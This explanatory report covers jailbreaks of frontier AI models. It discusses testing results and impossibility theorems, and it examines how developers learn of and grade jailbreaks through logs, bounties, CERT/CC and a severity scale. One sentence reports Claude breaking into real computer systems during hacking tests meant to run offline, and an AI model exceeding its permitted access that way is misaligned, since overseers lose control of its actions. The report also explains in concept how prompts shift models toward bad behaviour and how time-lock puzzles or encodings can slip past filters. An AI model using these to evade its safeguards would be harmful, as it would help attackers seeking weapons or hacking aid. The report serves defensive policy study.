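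Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and Davies calls the time an attack takes "a pretty rough metric". Later results don't clearly continue the increase. CNAS reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, and the institute needed only a few hours for its single-question jailbreak of Fable 5. But these were different tests, and the institute warned that the time it spent on Fable 5 can't be compared with its work on other models.

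A single model's resistance to jailbreaks also varies with the type of request. Davies described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A test that finds no jailbreak for biological misuse is therefore poor evidence that the same model will refuse to help with hacking, or that another developer's model is equally robust.

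AISI found little sign that models become harder to jailbreak as they become more capable. In data from a public competition, scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes most of the improvement in resistance to the effort that companies put into defences. It adds that greater capability can even help attackers, for example if they converse with the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring system can't decode.

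The inside access the institute had when it tested GPT-5.6 wasn't unusual. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers its classifier scores, and OpenAI has given the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards and models with some protections removed. An outsider would probably need more than seven hours to do the same work. But the institute has a small team and many models to test, while attackers as a group have no deadline.

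The institute's perfect record should make a bounty that finds no universal jailbreak less reassuring. Suppose that, because of this record, an observer starts out 95% sure that a new model has one, and that bounty hunters would find it at an average rate of once per 1,000 hours. They would then miss it in a 1,000-hour test about 37% of the time. After a test that finds nothing, the observer should still be about 87% sure that the jailbreak exists. If the bounty hunters were three times as effective, the figure would fall to about 49%. A clean test is stronger evidence when the testers are better, but in both cases the probability remains far from zero.

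### The same attacks on four developers' models

Testing is more useful for comparing models than for certifying them. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on four developers' flagship models in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then tried those that passed on 24 more, and ran the best on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

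| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They also depend on how they are calculated. When Timm and colleagues estimated the cost for each domain separately and corrected for near-duplicate attacks, they got $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting they tried.

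The $14,000 figure comes from the rule of three. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they calculated how common these could be without showing up in their search, and how much an attacker would have to spend to find one. Both models get the same figure in every domain because it reflects the size of the search. A larger search that also found nothing would have given a higher figure for the same models. The figure applies only to attackers who search in the same way, so someone with a better method might spend much less.

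The clean results also cover only a tiny part of what attackers could try. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations of techniques out of more than 100 million. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random draws means, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.3% of all combinations are universal against Fable 5. That still allows for about 300,000 of them. The expert's 500 failures make a number that high less plausible but don't rule it out. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which are often more powerful. GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this can matter, since the British institute had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of its own testing.

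The grading may also have hidden some jailbreaks. Automated graders judged whether each attack had worked, and they missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers found overall and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, a biology jailbreak that works every time would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. This may help explain why the cost estimates show no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, but it can't be the only reason, because the same procedure found ten in the older Grok 4.3. Strong filters are another likely reason, since most of the models blocked the great majority of plainly worded biology requests before answering.

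Even so, the gap between the developers remains. The graders rarely counted a failed attack as a success, so most of the jailbreaks they reported in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were probably real. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the project, describes the results as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that other developers already know how to stop, but it may still be vulnerable to other attacks if it passes.

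The gap also limits what any one developer can achieve by testing. If Fable 5 refuses to help with a weapon but Grok 4.5 can give similar help after a $58 search, an attacker will use Grok 4.5. Fable 5's stronger safeguards therefore matter most for tasks that only Fable 5 can do.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

More testing would narrow these uncertainties, but there are also theoretical reasons to doubt that it could ever remove them. CNAS makes the argument informally. A model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. More examples make it more accurate, but they can't determine how it will treat every possible prompt, so attackers can look for prompts it gets wrong. Two groups of researchers have proved more precise results, each under its own assumptions.

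Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component, P₊, and a badly behaved one, P₋:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before the user types anything. Safety training makes α very small, but a prompt changes the weights, just as evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. If a prompt contains text that the bad component would be much more likely to generate than the good one, the bad component's weight increases.

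The size of the shift depends on how different the components are. Wolf and colleagues assume that sentences typical of the bad component are more likely under it than under the good one, by an average of at least β on a logarithmic scale. Each such sentence therefore multiplies the odds of the bad component by roughly e^β, and n sentences multiply them by roughly e^(βn). Because this growth is exponential, enough sentences will make the bad component dominate, however small its starting weight, as long as that weight is above zero.

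To state the theorem, they score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They assume that the bad component's average score is never above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Then for any small margin ε, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the prompt needs about five sentences. Further training that makes the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences. Having the model write many answers and choosing the best-behaved one doesn't help much either, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers.

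The proof assumes that α is above zero, so it doesn't apply to a model with no badly behaved component. It also assumes that the two components remain distinguishable as the prompt gets longer. Wolf and colleagues tested these ideas on Llama 2, an openly available family of models from Meta, and found that behaviour deteriorated after about as many sentences as they had predicted. But they studied traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, not help with weapons. They also couldn't separate a real model into its components, so they trained another model to behave badly and used it as a stand-in.

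Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the model, not a classifier that reads the prompt and blocks it or stops the answer. Such a classifier differs from choosing the best of many answers because it can refuse to deliver any of them. The theorem also covers one kind of behaviour at a time, so it doesn't establish that a single prompt will work across a whole domain. Even a short prompt may be hard to find. The proof builds the prompt by drawing text from the bad component, and an attacker who can't do that may have to search for a long time.

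*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) is about classifiers. Its main theorem concerns a prompt filter with less computing power than the model it protects. This assumption is realistic because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive, and the developer would have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a moderately long computation to solve. Ball and colleagues imagine a prompt that looks innocent but conceals a harmful request inside such a puzzle. The model has enough computing power to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter has too little to solve it and so can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. If the filter blocks the harmful prompt, it must also block harmless ones.

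More precisely, they prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts for which every filter much faster than the model fails. The result assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers think likely but haven't proved. It also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals as it runs. This second assumption matters because current safeguards on Fable 5 and the larger GPT-5.6 models use the model's internal activations to detect harmful requests. The theorem doesn't show that such probes must fail, and Ball and colleagues conclude only that filters outside the model aren't enough.

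Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read the model's answers, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it concerns answers whose harm is difficult to recognise. Their example is a business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain kinds of client. They accept that if harm is easy to recognise, a filter for it is easy to build. Plain instructions for making a weapon are closer to the easy case, since a filter can usually read an answer that a novice can follow. An attacker could ask for an encoded answer, but would need a code that the model can write and the filter can't decode.

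The biggest gap between the theorem and practice is that Ball and colleagues constructed the model for the proof. They acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, and they don't show that Claude or GPT behaves in the same way. But they point out that weaknesses which looked artificial in theory have later caused real damage. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but one example doesn't show how often theoretical weaknesses lead to practical attacks.

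Neither theorem gives the time and money an attacker would have to spend on a particular model, which is what a developer most needs to know. Wolf and colleagues' formula gives the length of a prompt, not the time or money needed to find it, and Ball and colleagues' attack takes few resources only against a model built to be vulnerable to it. Both results are compatible with a universal jailbreak that costs $58 and with one that costs millions of dollars. Testing can distinguish between those cases, at least roughly, even though it can't show that no universal jailbreak exists.

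## How do developers learn of a jailbreak in a model already in use?

Testing can't show that a model has no universal jailbreak, so developers need to learn of new ones soon after someone finds them. A developer may notice an attack in its own logs or hear about it from a bounty hunter, an independent researcher, a government tester, another company or a stranger on social media. Attackers who want to stay hidden won't report themselves, so a developer is likely to detect them only through its logs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models.

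### Reviewing the logs

Automated review covers all the traffic a developer keeps, and it can be fast. The self-assessment method that Zhang and colleagues tested on Fable 5 checks a conversation after every reply, so it could flag an attack while it is still under way. But a single conversation may not look suspicious. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. Only a system with records of all of them can connect them. Similarly, a thief who uses a stolen password to enter a company's account looks like an employee until someone compares the activity with the account's normal use.

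For this reason, Anthropic stores prompts and answers from Fable and Mythos for at least 30 days. It then deletes them automatically unless it needs them for a safety investigation or must keep them by law. Automated systems review the stored data by default. The company's explanation is a good argument for keeping logs for some time, but it doesn't show why 30 days is the right length.

Log review can also fail because nobody searches the right logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of the company's own test records, not customer traffic, for cases where Claude had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests that were supposed to run offline. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and in July reported three incidents. In August, while gathering material for an outside evaluator, it came across a fourth incident,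 from January, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The wide search is encouraging because it shows that a developer can check an enormous number of records once it knows what to look for. But Anthropic found the January incident about seven months after it happened. If those transcripts had been customer traffic under the 30-day rule, Anthropic would probably have deleted them by then. A month of logs is much less useful for attacks that go unnoticed for half a year than for those that raise suspicion quickly.

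### What retention costs customers

Many businesses had zero-data-retention agreements, under which Anthropic doesn't store their prompts and answers. The 30-day rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day Fable 5 launched, and according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* it applies on every platform that offers these models. Forrester, in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, warned businesses that the rule overrode their existing agreements and that they couldn't opt out. Customers who wanted to use Fable 5 through AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had to agree explicitly to share data with Anthropic. At launch, AWS had no menu for this, so customers had to change the setting through software. Individual subscribers noticed little, because Anthropic already kept their data for a time.

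The amount of data can be large. In the forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a commenter replying to lebovic pointed out that for someone who uses Claude as a coding agent, "all traffic" is more or less the whole codebase.

Banks, law firms and drug companies that let another company store their data may also have to notify their own customers, change contracts and arrange audits. Some must follow rules about who can read certain documents, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic employee checking a flagged conversation might not be allowed to.

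Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, but they can send warnings directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, though the cloud provider bills the customer for storage and data transfer. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

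This solves the privacy problem better than the detection problem. If a warning goes only to the customer, Anthropic's staff may never see the jailbreak that caused it, so they couldn't patch it. The announcement also leaves open whether the system can link the parts of an attack spread across accounts at several companies. An attacker could also use credentials stolen from a large, regulated customer, such as a bank. Anthropic gave stolen credentials as one of its reasons for keeping logs, though it may reasonably think that such customers are unlikely to be attackers themselves.

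Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention until the new system was ready, so it temporarily gave up the monitoring of those customers that it had described as necessary in June. Retention remains the general rule, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Fable 5.2 among the models that require 30 days of retention unless the company expressly authorises an exception.

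### The biology bounty and the cyber programme

A researcher who reports a jailbreak can explain the method, which the developer often can't learn from logs. Anthropic has two main programmes for such reports, with very different terms.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Anthropic previously offered up to $15,000 in an invitation-only bounty, but researchers can now apply through a form. Those accepted get the questions and free access to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced public model, and they can submit reports all year. One stated aim is to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks.

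In July 2026, after the dispute with the US government over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a separate programme for jailbreaks related to hacking. This programme and the existing one both run on HackerOne, a platform that companies use to receive reports of security flaws.

| | Biology bounty | Cyber programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Researchers whom Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| Reward | Up to $35,000 | None |
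| Confidentiality agreement | Required | None |
| Publishing the finding | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the finder has coordinated the timing with Anthropic |
| Warning other developers | No clear right | Explicitly allowed |
| Who judges the report | Anthropic, using an internal rubric | Anthropic, which has published a draft severity scale |

OpenAI's biology bounty resembles Anthropic's. Researchers must apply, and the confidentiality agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message.

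Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that Anthropic's two programmes differ because of outside pressure, not because of the risks involved. After the June order, Anthropic badly needed to show that it handled reports of hacking jailbreaks well, while no comparable crisis had occurred in biology. The timing fits this explanation, but the risks could also explain the difference. Computer security has a long tradition of publishing flaws so that defenders can repair them. A recipe for a pathogen has no equivalent repair, so it makes sense to be more careful with methods for extracting one from a model. Both explanations could be partly right.

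The open programme's own weakness is that it doesn't pay. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market. Public credit will satisfy some researchers, but probably not malicious ones.

### What the confidentiality agreements protect

Developers have a strong reason for some secrecy, since publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed lets attackers use it. Attackers may also be able to alter a blocked jailbreak until it works again, which is probably the best defence of Anthropic's rule that participants may not disclose "even resolved" jailbreaks without consent. Participants also see the programme's test questions and may learn details of its classifiers, which would help attackers directly.

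Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication is dangerous, but they object that the bounty agreements cover too much and restrict publication indefinitely. In ordinary computer security, researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the company fixed it, then published. They could still warn other affected companies privately during those months, which the bounty agreements don't clearly allow.

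The lack of a clear right to warn others is the hardest part to justify. Suppose a participant finds a jailbreak in Claude that also works on Gemini and Grok. Anthropic could fix Claude within days while the other two stayed open to the same attack, and the participant, the only outsider who knew about it, might be breaking a contract by telling Google. A private message to another developer's safety team gives nothing to attackers, so the danger of publishing a jailbreak doesn't justify restricting such warnings. Anthropic could still consent to the warning, but the participant would have to ask and wait.

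Anthropic is more open about other kinds of flaw. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers conventional security problems, it asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. In the rules of its ordinary security bounty, it says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose flaws publicly. When it finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to follow the industry's disclosure norms. To let biology researchers warn other developers, Anthropic would therefore only have to extend its existing practice.

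Confidentiality also makes it harder to check how developers judge the reports. In both biology bounties, the company that built the safeguards decides how serious a jailbreak is, using criteria that outsiders can't see. This is a conflict of interest even if the company grades every report fairly, because it would rather announce that its model survived testing than that someone found a serious flaw. A participant who disagrees with a grade can't publish the evidence. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers and has personal contacts at others. He reports that even his organisation finds that companies dispute severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. This is only one side's account, and FAR.AI might gain from a system that gave outside testers a larger role.

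### Developers without a channel

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Those programmes cover problems such as stolen company data or access to other people's accounts.

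Google considers a disclosure programme the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers that users report bad answers inside the product. This view has some merit, because a software bug usually has one cause that an engineer can remove, while a jailbreak may be one of thousands of prompts that exploit the same weakness. If Google paid for each one, it could spend a lot of money and staff time on reports without making the model much safer.

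Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples. Even if they are wrong, Google's argument has another problem, because early warning is more valuable when a fix is slow. A developer that knows about a jailbreak it can't fix for a year can still watch for people using it or restrict access to the affected capability.

In-product reporting doesn't provide much warning either. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form about unlawful content. They got no acknowledgement after marking an answer, and the form included a warning that Google might not act. Neither option had a place to describe the method behind the answer, so Google could learn that one answer was harmful without learning that the same method would produce hundreds more.

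SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

The safety team may simply have been too small to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may instead fear creating a record that could help victims sue them for negligence. They show that AI companies care about liability (OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited it, then withdrew its support), but they have no direct evidence that any company ignored a jailbreak report for this reason.

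Researchers also have legal worries, because probing a model for harmful answers breaks most developers' terms of use. Companies often promise not to take legal action against people who report ordinary security flaws in good faith, but if a company's reporting programme excludes jailbreaks, that promise may not protect the people who find them.

### Government testers, partner companies and public posts

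Government testers report directly to the developer and often know its safeguards better than any other outsider. The British AI Security Institute was still working on its attack on Fable 5 when the model went on sale, so its testing can still be useful after release. But it concentrates on the most serious dangers, so it is unlikely to find every jailbreak.

Partner companies may find a jailbreak while using or testing a model, and they have contacts at the developer who will read their report. Assessing the report can still take time. Anthropic worked with Amazon and the US government for about two weeks to review the jailbreak behind the June order.

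Security firms also keep their own collections of jailbreaks. One firm, 0DIN, announced that eleven techniques already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of release. In Anthropic's launch tests, however, 30 publicly known jailbreaks failed on questions about hacking. Both results could be true if 0DIN asked about other subjects or got answers that were only mildly harmful. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in reporting a high count. Still, a developer could learn a lot with little effort by testing each new model against such a catalogue before release.

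Public posts reach the developer and potential attackers at the same time, and they are often unreliable. When a researcher claimed in June to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and told SecurityWeek that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5. It concluded that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also searched recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous material past the safeguards. Staff knew from the public claim what to look for, and they could check the stored logs to see whether others had already done what the researcher claimed. Outsiders can't see the logs, so they have to take Anthropic's word for the result.

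Journalists sometimes test models themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election*, reported that the news site Transformer had jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6 through a long conversation. Less than two weeks before the midterm elections, the model produced an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting in them. Opus 4.6 was several versions old by then, and election manipulation is outside the biology and hacking programmes. Press reports can therefore reveal problems that the official channels don't cover, but the public can read them as soon as the developer can.

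Some people announce a jailbreak but withhold the method. In July 2026, the jailbreaker known as Pliny claimed to have one that worked on all the leading models, but didn't release it. Withholding the method keeps it from attackers who can't work it out independently, but it also means that developers can't patch it and nobody else can judge the claim. If Pliny tried the method on the companies' own services, their logs may contain it, but staff would have to recognise it among millions of other conversations. To warn every developer, a researcher with such a jailbreak would have to approach each one separately, including some that don't accept such reports.

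### When one jailbreak affects many companies

Developers can learn of a jailbreak from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles security flaws that affect several companies at once. Since 1988 it has taken in reports, passed them to the affected companies and published advisories after an agreed period. In April 2025 it did this for jailbreaks. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covered two methods that worked, with almost the same wording, on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. One of them, which its finder called "Inception", also worked on Meta's AI.

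CERT/CC notified most of the companies on 6 March, 50 days before it published its advisory. Meta had 38 days' notice, and X, which ran Grok, had only 17. Of the seven companies whose responses the advisory lists, only DeepSeek sent a statement for publication. It called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture, though it promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC recorded no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X.

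The companies may have done more than this record suggests. CERT/CC also wrote that various vendors had changed their services to block the jailbreaks. It rated each method as low in severity on its own, so the companies may not have thought a public reply was urgent. But CERT/CC could only warn the companies, not require them to reply, and a user reading the advisory couldn't tell which services were now safe.

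One complaint suggests that the problem may have lasted much longer. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report of 5 December, describes a researcher who had worked with CERT staff and publicly described seven jailbreaks in July, two of which worked on Claude. He had reported these two to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market launch in November, he retried one and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. He says that Anthropic hasn't answered his messages, and argues that even the simplest blocklist would have stopped prompts Anthropic already had.

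The researcher calls this jailbreak Inception. If it is the one in the 2025 advisory, as the name and the link to CERT suggest, Anthropic first heard of it about 20 months before the retest. "Resolved" might have meant only that Anthropic had closed the report, which would be a failure of communication. It might also have meant that the fix worked on the models of the time and failed on a later one, which would be a failure to retest old jailbreaks on new models. In either case, the researcher had no independent body to turn to that could check the fix and reopen the report.

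A jailbreak of this kind isn't necessarily dangerous. iGuRu.gr lists answers ranging from petrol bomb recipes, which are easy to find elsewhere, to advice on enriching uranium, whose harm would depend on how detailed and accurate it was. But the reporting system should work best when the jailbreak is known, its finder is named and the prompts haven't changed. If it fails under those conditions, it is unlikely to do better with a subtle attack that an anonymous researcher reports once.

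### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make some changes straight away. Confidentiality agreements should continue to cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers should be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to warn governments and other affected developers. Companies should publish their grading criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them. If a company overrules an independent expert's grade, its leadership should have to approve the decision, and the company should include the case in published statistics.

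For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. A researcher would send it one report. Its staff would verify the researcher's identity, grade the jailbreak on a standard scale with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would then have a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would pay the researcher a reward from a fund that the developers finance, and it would publish how often each model was jailbroken, how severely, and how long the fixes took.

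This would fix most of the failures above. Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI would have reached a person, and a bounty hunter wouldn't need one company's permission to warn another. Published repair times would also give developers a reason to patch jailbreaks quickly, which private reports don't.

A clearinghouse would also create risks. An organisation that holds working jailbreaks for every leading model would be an obvious target for spies and criminals, and one break-in could expose all the jailbreaks. Fixed deadlines are also harder to set for models than for software. If a developer can't block a method within the agreed period, the clearinghouse has to choose between publishing something dangerous and extending the secrecy, perhaps repeatedly. People may have already downloaded some of the affected models, and no developer can patch those copies. The clearinghouse could reduce the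 danger by publishing only that a jailbreak exists and how severe it is, which is close to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released FLARE-AI, a free, open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. Researchers with no contacts at the AI companies can use it to report a flaw. But it relies on those companies choosing to respond, and in 2025 most of them gave CERT/CC no statement to publish.

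The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about jailbreaks and defences. Under it, a company could warn its competitors faster than any outside body could, and the researcher wouldn't have to break a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use the agreement. Without those figures, a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company can't know whether the others will hear of it.

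## How is the severity of a reported jailbreak judged?

Once a report arrives, the developer has to decide whether to start work on a fix at once or leave it for a later update, and governments have to decide whether to step in. In June 2026 they had no common scale for severity, and Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was. In early July, Anthropic published Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft scale that covers only hacking. It developed the scale with companies that use its strongest models for defence.

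### Four scores and five levels

Reviewers give a jailbreak four scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is 4, for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and only an expert can tell which parts work.
- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
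- **Ease of weaponization** is how little work it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack. A single prompt that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a step in between for techniques that ordinary red-teaming would find.

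Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns knowledge of language models. A jailbreak could produce work that impresses a professional hacker but take an expert in prompting a week to operate.

Reviewers add the four scores to get a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each level were five times as serious as the one below, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

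Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger. If one extra point on any axis triples it, for example, two extra points make a jailbreak nine times as dangerous, whichever axes they come from. But a zero on such a scale is only the lowest step, so a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still collect points for being public, broad and easy to use. Anthropic prevents this by stopping the scoring when capability gain is zero and rating the jailbreak CJS-0. According to Mitchell, one of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that produces a basic database attack found in common tutorials.

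A second rule lets reviewers raise the calculated level if they think the scores understate the danger, but not lower it. Besides the reasons already mentioned (one very dangerous answer, or no fix expected soon), they can raise it when a jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with others that are still unpatched.

### The Log4Shell example

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time, so a jailbreak's level can change even if the model's behaviour doesn't. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw that became public in December 2021, in logging software that a huge number of Java programs use.

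Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find the Log4Shell vulnerability. In two versions of the example, this happens in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. In the third version, it happens today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

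An attacker could still use Log4Shell to break into an unpatched server and do real damage. But the attacker wouldn't have needed the jailbreak, so blocking it wouldn't have prevented the damage.

Reviewers might also need to raise the level in the 2021 case, because a jailbreak that worked only for Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth.

The example is simpler than a real report because it treats the jailbreak and the flaw as one thing. A researcher who reports a jailbreak today might demonstrate it on Log4Shell because that flaw is old and safe to discuss, but the same technique might also get the model to find unknown flaws. Reviewers who scored only the demonstration would give the jailbreak a zero, so they need to try the technique on harder targets before scoring it.

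### An invented jailbreak before and after publication

Suppose a specialist team spends four months developing text that removes a model's safeguards against hacking. The text works on the first try, across every kind of attack, and the model then does expert-level work that no other public tool can match. The team reports the jailbreak privately, but someone leaks the text a month later. Several years after that, free tools can do everything the jailbroken model could.

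| | Private | Leaked | Other tools have caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | Full score | Full score | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Full score | Full score | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | Full score | Not scored |
| Result | Full scores on three axes out of four | CJS-4 | CJS-0 |

The leaked version closely matches a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Mitchell reports that Anthropic rated that prompt CJS-4. If the four axes are weighted equally, the private version scores three-quarters of the maximum total.

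Whether that difference is large enough depends on how many people the leak reaches. If the number who know the technique rises from five to 50,000, the danger could easily grow by more than the "several times" that separates two levels. A leak could also happen overnight, while a fix might take days, so a developer that sets its pace by the private score could face a critical jailbreak before the patch is finished. It would be safer to plan the repair around the score the jailbreak would get if it leaked, at least when capability gain and breadth are high.

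Discoverability is also the least clearly defined of the four. Anthropic gives the full score to a technique "so easy to find that it might as well be public", and a score of zero to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter found in ten minutes fits both descriptions. The full score seems right, because other people could find it just as quickly even if the reporter tells no one. Reviewers could settle such cases by estimating what an attacker would have to pay to find a working jailbreak, as FAR.AI does in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. In FAR.AI's random search, the average cost for Grok 4.5 was $58, which is so low that keeping a jailbreak secret offers very little protection.

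### Should other models count as existing tools?

Anthropic includes other companies' AI models among the tools an attacker already has. It had used the same comparison in June to argue that Amazon's finding was minor. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. Amazon's report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce that demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

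The argument for this comparison is that attackers choose the easiest route. If a free model will find a flaw on request, an attacker has no reason to jailbreak Fable 5 to find it, and blocking Fable 5 from finding it mostly inconveniences defenders.

But it is hard to make the comparison fairly. A weaker model may recognise a flaw when pointed to the right few lines of code, yet never find it in a program with a million lines. Anthropic doesn't say in its post how much guidance the other models had or how many attempts they needed. Even if two models can both find a flaw, an attacker would gain much more from one that takes five minutes than from one that needs a month of computing. Anthropic does allow for this, since Mitchell reports that a jailbreak can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources that an attack requires.

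Developers might give a low severity score to a jailbreak that works on every leading model, even though it would be more dangerous than one that worked on Claude alone. Anthropic could say that attackers gain little from a jailbroken Claude because they could use a jailbroken GPT, and OpenAI could make the same argument about a jailbroken GPT. Anthropic could avoid this problem by comparing a jailbroken Claude only with what other models will do while their safeguards are working.

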